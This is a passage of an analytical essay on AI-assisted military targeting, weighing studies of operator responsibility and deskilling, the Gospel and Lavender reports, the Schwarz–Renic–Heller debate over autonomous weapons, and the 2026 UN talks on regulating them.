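Schwarz cares about whether an operator feels the weight of what she approves, and an operator can catch errors without feeling it. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Don't blame me*. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten short videos the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the overseer had seven seconds to respond. The screen showed six possible actions, but for some groups an AI system had greyed out all but four, two or one of them as unsafe. In the final round every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

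People with a single available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. They did not compensate by holding the system's developer more responsible. They were free to reject the action, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. People with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from one another.

An officer who sees one target and an approve button is roughly in the position of the single-action group, so this result supports Schwarz. It also suggests an easy remedy, showing the officer a second option. But if the software has drawn up a bad list, an officer who picks from it may feel fully responsible for a choice that the software has mostly determined. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering such "pseudo-choices". Schwarz wants people to feel responsible because they have judged the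 case themselves, and a designer could apparently produce that feeling without much of the judgment. The experiment also involved a crashed delivery drone, which is far less serious than a person's death, so the result may not carry over to decisions to kill.

### Does the skill fade?

Deskilling happens too slowly to observe in a 12-minute survey, but some medical studies have examined it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The clinics switched the software on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

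In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without the software. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The software may not be the cause. The clinics did not randomise the periods before and after its arrival, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed to workload in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have missed more.

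A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI assistance. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% afterwards. The experienced doctors' rate stayed between 26% and 29% throughout. Neither group's rate changed significantly from the first period to the last, although some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period.

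Pedersen and colleagues think the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the loss may be temporary. That would be better news for hospitals than for armies, which do not plan to give up the software. Like the Polish doctors, a targeting officer would rely on the system most of the time, and would have to manage without it when it fails.

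Both studies measure a perceptual skill, not a moral one. A pathologist can confirm whether an adenoma is present, but no laboratory test can establish whether a strike was worth a man's life. The Polish result makes it more plausible that people look less carefully once a machine usually does the looking. An officer who looks less carefully at a street will also notice fewer of the things that ought to trouble her, so a perceptual loss could lead to a moral one, though neither team tested this.

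### Fewer errors and weaker scrutiny

An army might reply that all these problems shrink as the software improves. Suppose a system makes 1,000 strike recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewers catch 30 of the errors and approve the other 70. The army then buys a better system, which makes only 10 errors in 1,000. The reviewers, now used to the system being right, catch 1 error and approve 9 wrong strikes instead of 70.

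This is a great improvement, and it would be perverse to keep the old system for the sake of the reviewers' moral development. Even if they had caught no errors, the better system would have led to only 10 wrong strikes.

However, the reviewers now catch 10% of the errors, down from 30%. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, but if the reviewers are also looking less carefully, the army has a problem when conditions change. Suppose a faulty update or a move to an unfamiliar city pushes the number of errors back up to 100. If the reviewers still catch 10%, they will approve 90 wrong strikes, more than the 70 they approved with the old system. They will also approve 90 if the software keeps its new accuracy but the army uses its speed to consider 10,000 targets instead of 1,000.

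Schwarz also objects to how the 990 correct recommendations were handled, if the reviewers barely read them. An engineer could propose an even better system, and perhaps fewer strikes, but that would not satisfy her.

The definition of an error also matters. If a recommendation is wrong only when the target is unlawful, then a recommendation to target Scharre's girl with the goats would not count as an error, and a reviewer who had learned that the system was always right would have had little practice in refusing recommendations.

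## AI-assisted targeting and the dispute over human restraint, 2023 to 2026

If targeting software keeps improving, armies will say that it fights more humanely than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, has argued that engineers can build robots that never get angry or frustrated. Schwarz and Neil Renic, who also studies the ethics of military technology, agree that angry and frightened soldiers commit atrocities. But they argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that people have also done some of the worst killing in history calmly, by following a system.

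### Killing by system

Renic and Schwarz object to violence organised mainly through calculation, classification and optimisation, and they think autonomous weapons always work this way. They do not object to every system, since armies need organisation and the laws of war are themselves a system.

This kind of violence affects how armies see their targets. In the Second Boer War, the British swept the countryside in drives organised like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of guerrillas. In Vietnam, US defence secretary Robert McNamara relied on body counts, and American troops came to see anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy. In the later US drone programme, according to an intelligence source, analysts knew a target as a "selector" and eventually stopped using the person's name.

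An autonomous weapon classifies people statistically. Engineers train a neural network on labelled images, which it processes as arrays of numbers. The network then estimates how likely a new image is to show an enemy. The system may also combine data on people's behaviour to infer who looks like a threat. The person it selects can neither find out why nor object. Renic and Schwarz argue that the offence to human dignity lies in this process rather than in the physical harm, which is the same whether a person or a machine picks the target.

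Renic and Schwarz base their account of the people who kill on the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in 1973 how the usual inhibitions against violence break down. He found that people defer to an authority that approves the killing, turn the work into a routine in which moral questions seldom come up, and stop seeing the victims as human. Renic and Schwarz think a computer can serve as the authority because it seems neutral and better informed than its operator. The operator concentrates on following the procedure correctly and makes fewer real decisions. Kelman thought people who work like this also lose some of their own humanity.

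Renic and Schwarz say that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide. Their examples best support a narrower claim, that when leaders want more killing, a system leaves fewer people in a position to object. British and American commanders wanted large numbers of enemy dead and rewarded their troops for producing them, so a system with strict limits might have reduced the killing. President Obama said that the machinery of the drone programme "started becoming too easy", and that he imposed reforms to remind everyone that it wasn't target practice. His account is good evidence that standards slip, but it also suggests that leaders can do something about it.

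### The Gospel and Lavender

In late November 2023, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israel's military was using software called the Gospel to generate bombing targets in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the software produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war.

Renic and Schwarz responded in *Inhuman-in-the-loop* in December, when the death toll in Gaza had passed 18,000. They acknowledge that the Gospel is not an autonomous weapon, because operators, lawyers and other officials decide whether to attack. They find little comfort in this because the operators are unlikely to know what data the system uses, how its success rate was measured, or how the latest update affected its accuracy. People under time pressure also tend to act rather than wait. Renic and Schwarz conclude that such systems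 exist to expand the list of targets rather than refine it.

They had no direct evidence of how the operators behaved. More evidence came in April 2024, when +972 reported on Lavender, a system that marks people, whereas the Gospel mainly marks buildings. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the target was a man. According to the report, the military approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

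The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives. It said that its information systems are tools for analysts, who must independently check that each target complies with international law and the military's own directives. If analysts did this with enough time to do it properly, Schwarz's complaint would be much weaker. But if the officers' account is accurate, the checks were close to the empty approval she had described in 2021.

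It is hard to say how many deaths the software caused. Renic and Schwarz also blame hostility towards Palestinians and a military that had explicitly renounced a more restrictive approach to targeting. An army with that policy would have killed many civilians without the software, but Kochavi's figures suggest that it would have run short of targets much sooner. The slowness of human analysts had limited the bombing, whether or not anybody intended it to, and the software removed that limit.

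### Would machines fight more humanely?

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law and security at the University of Copenhagen, defended autonomous weapons in a 2023 article in the Harvard National Security Journal. He argued that critics idealise human soldiers, who are in fact tired, frightened and subject to many cognitive biases that training is unlikely to remove. He predicted that machines would eventually comply with international humanitarian law better than soldiers do.

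Schwarz and Renic replied that critics know how badly soldiers behave, but think it matters that a soldier understands what it means to kill. Heller had pointed out that soldiers sometimes fire at a place without knowing who is there, and that navies have long had weapons such as CAPTOR, a mine that launches a torpedo at a passing submarine. Schwarz and Renic answered that a soldier who fires blindly still understands what the decision involves, and that the newer systems choose targets with more autonomy and using much broader criteria.

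Schwarz and Renic are most persuasive when they challenge Heller's evidence. He cited a company's claim that its software recognised objects with 94.78% accuracy, and a figure of nearly 95% for a weapons scanner. The second figure came from a promotional video for a product designed for places like shopping malls and hotels. Schwarz and Renic look instead at how armies use these systems. In Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to find and propose targets, an operator could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

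They also say that AI is useful mainly for narrow tasks in closed environments. That claim has become much less convincing as general-purpose models have improved, although a model that writes excellent software may still fail to recognise a man surrendering in heavy rain.

In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller concedes that states must not rely on what companies say, and that machines may need decades to match soldiers in dense cities and may never do so. But he argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon only where it can show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. Bad data and unrealistic tests therefore count against machines only if soldiers' training is better. Heller doubts that it is, because no exercise can reproduce the fear of death. Training for machines does not need to reproduce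 that fear, because machines do not feel it.

Heller then asks whether his critics would still reject a weapon that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. If they would, they are accepting avoidable deaths, and if not, they disagree with him only about what the technology will be able to do. Heller is right to press Schwarz and Renic on this, because they do not give a clear answer. In setting out the critics' case, they describe autonomous machines as "permanently outside the human institution of law", which would make accuracy irrelevant, but they spend much of their reply on accuracy.

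Heller also asks why war would become more violent if the machines doing the killing had no idea of the value of life, and says that Schwarz and Renic never explain this. But *Crimes of Dispassion*, which they cite, does offer an explanation, which is that people inside such systems have fewer occasions to object. He doesn't discuss this explanation, though the reply mentions the history only in passing.

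His remarks about mercy are less convincing. He thinks that sparing people whom soldiers may legally kill is more likely to make war inhumane than humane, partly because compassion comes mixed with bias and anger. That is hard to believe in the case of Scharre's team, who did not shoot the girl with the goats.

The two sides also disagree about the law. Heller says it depends mostly on visible facts, such as a uniform, raised hands or a white flag, which a machine could learn to recognise. He allows that some cases need human judgment, such as two boys playing with toy guns. Schwarz and Renic call his view of the law too narrow, but they don't give an example of a rule that a machine could not follow. The duty to keep civilian harm proportionate would have been an obvious example, since it requires somebody to weigh lives against military advantage.

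Marta Bo, who also replied to Heller, objects that most armies will combine people and machines instead of choosing between them. Heller says that Israel's use of Lavender and the Gospel gives "significant cause for concern". He argues, however, that automation bias does harm only when the machine is wrong, and that when the machine is right, the danger is that a person will overrule it. He concludes that armies should keep humans in the loop only if they cannot trust the machine.

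This is logical, but an army has to find out whether it can trust the machine in a particular city in a particular week. It usually does this by having people check the targets, as Israeli staff reportedly did with Lavender. If reviewers approve everything, the army loses one of its main ways of noticing that the machine has got worse.

Heller's standard also leaves out the number of attacks, so a weapon that errs less often than soldiers could still kill more civilians if it attacks more often. Heller says that his position, unlike his critics', is falsifiable, but he predicts only that machines will outperform soldiers "one day". Without a date, it is hard to see what would prove him wrong.

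### Ethics and legal compliance

Heller judges weapons mainly by whether they comply with the law. In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz (2025) argues that this kind of thinking leaves out most of ethics, and she partly blames philosophers for it. Her main example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. Philosophers change the details to see which ones affect the answer. Schwarz thinks this encourages people to treat a moral decision as a calculation, much as armies do when they estimate how many civilians a strike might kill. In her view, this reduces the potential victims to data and makes the officer who does the calculation a component of the system.

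This is unfair to the philosophers, many of whom use trolley cases to show that the number of lives saved does not alone determine what is right. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it, although either act would kill one person and save five. Commanders also need to count the people a strike is likely to kill. A commander who didn't care whether it would kill three civilians or 30 would be much worse than one who counted. Schwarz's actual claim is the more modest one that counting the dead is not enough.

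Her objection to checklists is stronger. She says the laws of war and the principles of just war were meant to make people think carefully about what they were doing, not to serve as a list of boxes to tick. Once software applies the rules, the restraints they express become variables that whoever controls the system can adjust, including the limit on civilian deaths.

In her September 2026 essay for Ethics & International Affairs, Schwarz criticises the phrase "responsible AI" on similar grounds. She considers work on responsible design and policy important, but says it mostly concerns what a system needs to be lawful, and that lawful acts can be unethical. She traces the word "responsibility" to Latin words meaning "again" and "to pledge". On this account, being responsible means answering to the people one's actions affect and treating them as human beings instead of datapoints.

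The account explains why "responsible AI" is an odd phrase, since software cannot answer to anybody, though the origin of a word proves nothing about ethics. The account is also very demanding, because the dead cannot ask why they were targeted and their families may never learn who approved the strike. An army that took it seriously would presumably have to investigate its strikes and explain them to the families, whether or not it had used AI.

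Schwarz recommends that armies resist the pressure to kill faster and on a larger scale, ask more of the people involved, and consider the most restrictive ideas about when violence is permissible. She says those people should make a habit of seeing humans as humans, not as objects on a screen. The 2026 essay adds that people should ask whether their current actions will lead to a more violent future.

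This advice does not tell an army which systems to buy or reject, but an army could turn it into rules, such as a minimum time for each target, a daily limit on approvals, or a requirement that a named officer write down the reasons for each strike. Such rules would make the army slower, as Schwarz wants, and might get some of its own soldiers killed. Schwarz told Computer Weekly that companies selling products and policymakers enamoured with AI increasingly drown out calls for restraint.

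### Can refusing AI be wrong?

Lukas Filler shares many of Schwarz's worries in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*. Filler warns that AI can act as a "moral car wash", letting leaders feel that a technical process authorised the violence rather than that they chose it. Like Schwarz, Filler holds that obeying the rules is not the same as exercising judgment, and that even a justified killing should weigh on the person who ordered it.

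But Filler thinks armies create accountability gaps by choice or through negligence, and the technology does not make them inevitable. A navy can relieve a captain of command after a collision that happened while she was asleep, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. Likewise, a commander who sets the limits of an autonomous weapon remains responsible for what it does within them. Most of the moral decisions then come before the attack, when people test the system, restrict its use and decide whether to deploy it. Filler would deny authority over the weapon to any commander who cannot explain when the system is reliable. Logs of what the system evaluated may even make it easier to hold commanders to account than when they relied on memory and instinct.

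This answers Sparrow's question about whom to blame well, but it answers Schwarz less completely. The captain's case shows that a navy can hold her responsible for something she did not see. But a commander who approves a category of targets has not considered the particular man the weapon kills days later, however carefully the commander tested the weapon.

Filler's challenge to people who would refuse the technology is harder for Schwarz to answer. Filler argues that if an AI system would kill fewer civilians than the alternative, a commander who rejects it to keep a clear conscience is accepting avoidable deaths, and so bears moral guilt whether they use the system or not.

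It is hard to know when this is true. Filler imagines a commander who prefers a predictable human process to an AI option that is more precise but "less proven". If the option is less proven, the commander may not know that it is more precise. Elsewhere in the chapter, Filler says that a simple, predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands. The strength of the argument against refusal therefore depends on whether an army has good evidence from similar conditions or only a manufacturer's figures.

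The announcement for the Swedish Defence University's *Open seminar* (2026) lists a discussion on 8 October between Schwarz and Keith Dear, a former Royal Air Force intelligence officer who now runs an AI strategy firm. According to the announcement, Dear thinks machines will make judgments in any case, so the task is to make human and machine judgment complement each other. That would work best where people can spot the machine's mistakes, as the West Point cadets often could, and is less promising for an officer who has only a score and a name.

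### The United Nations decision

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to draw up international rules on autonomous weapons. They aim to finish the rules by 2028, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), but opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel weakened the agreement and left open whether the rules would be legally binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The countries instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said in its headline that there was "no firm commitment to rein them in".

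Rules on autonomous weapons may not cover decision-support systems. The widely used definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross leaves out systems that need human intervention. It would exclude the Gospel and Lavender, because a person approves each target.

The drafters could cover some of these systems by defining human intervention. If an approval counted only when the person had the time and information to refuse, an army that gave its officers 20 seconds to decide might legally be operating an autonomous weapon. But the drafters must work by consensus, so any country can block such a definition, including the United States and Israel, whose targeting systems it might cover.
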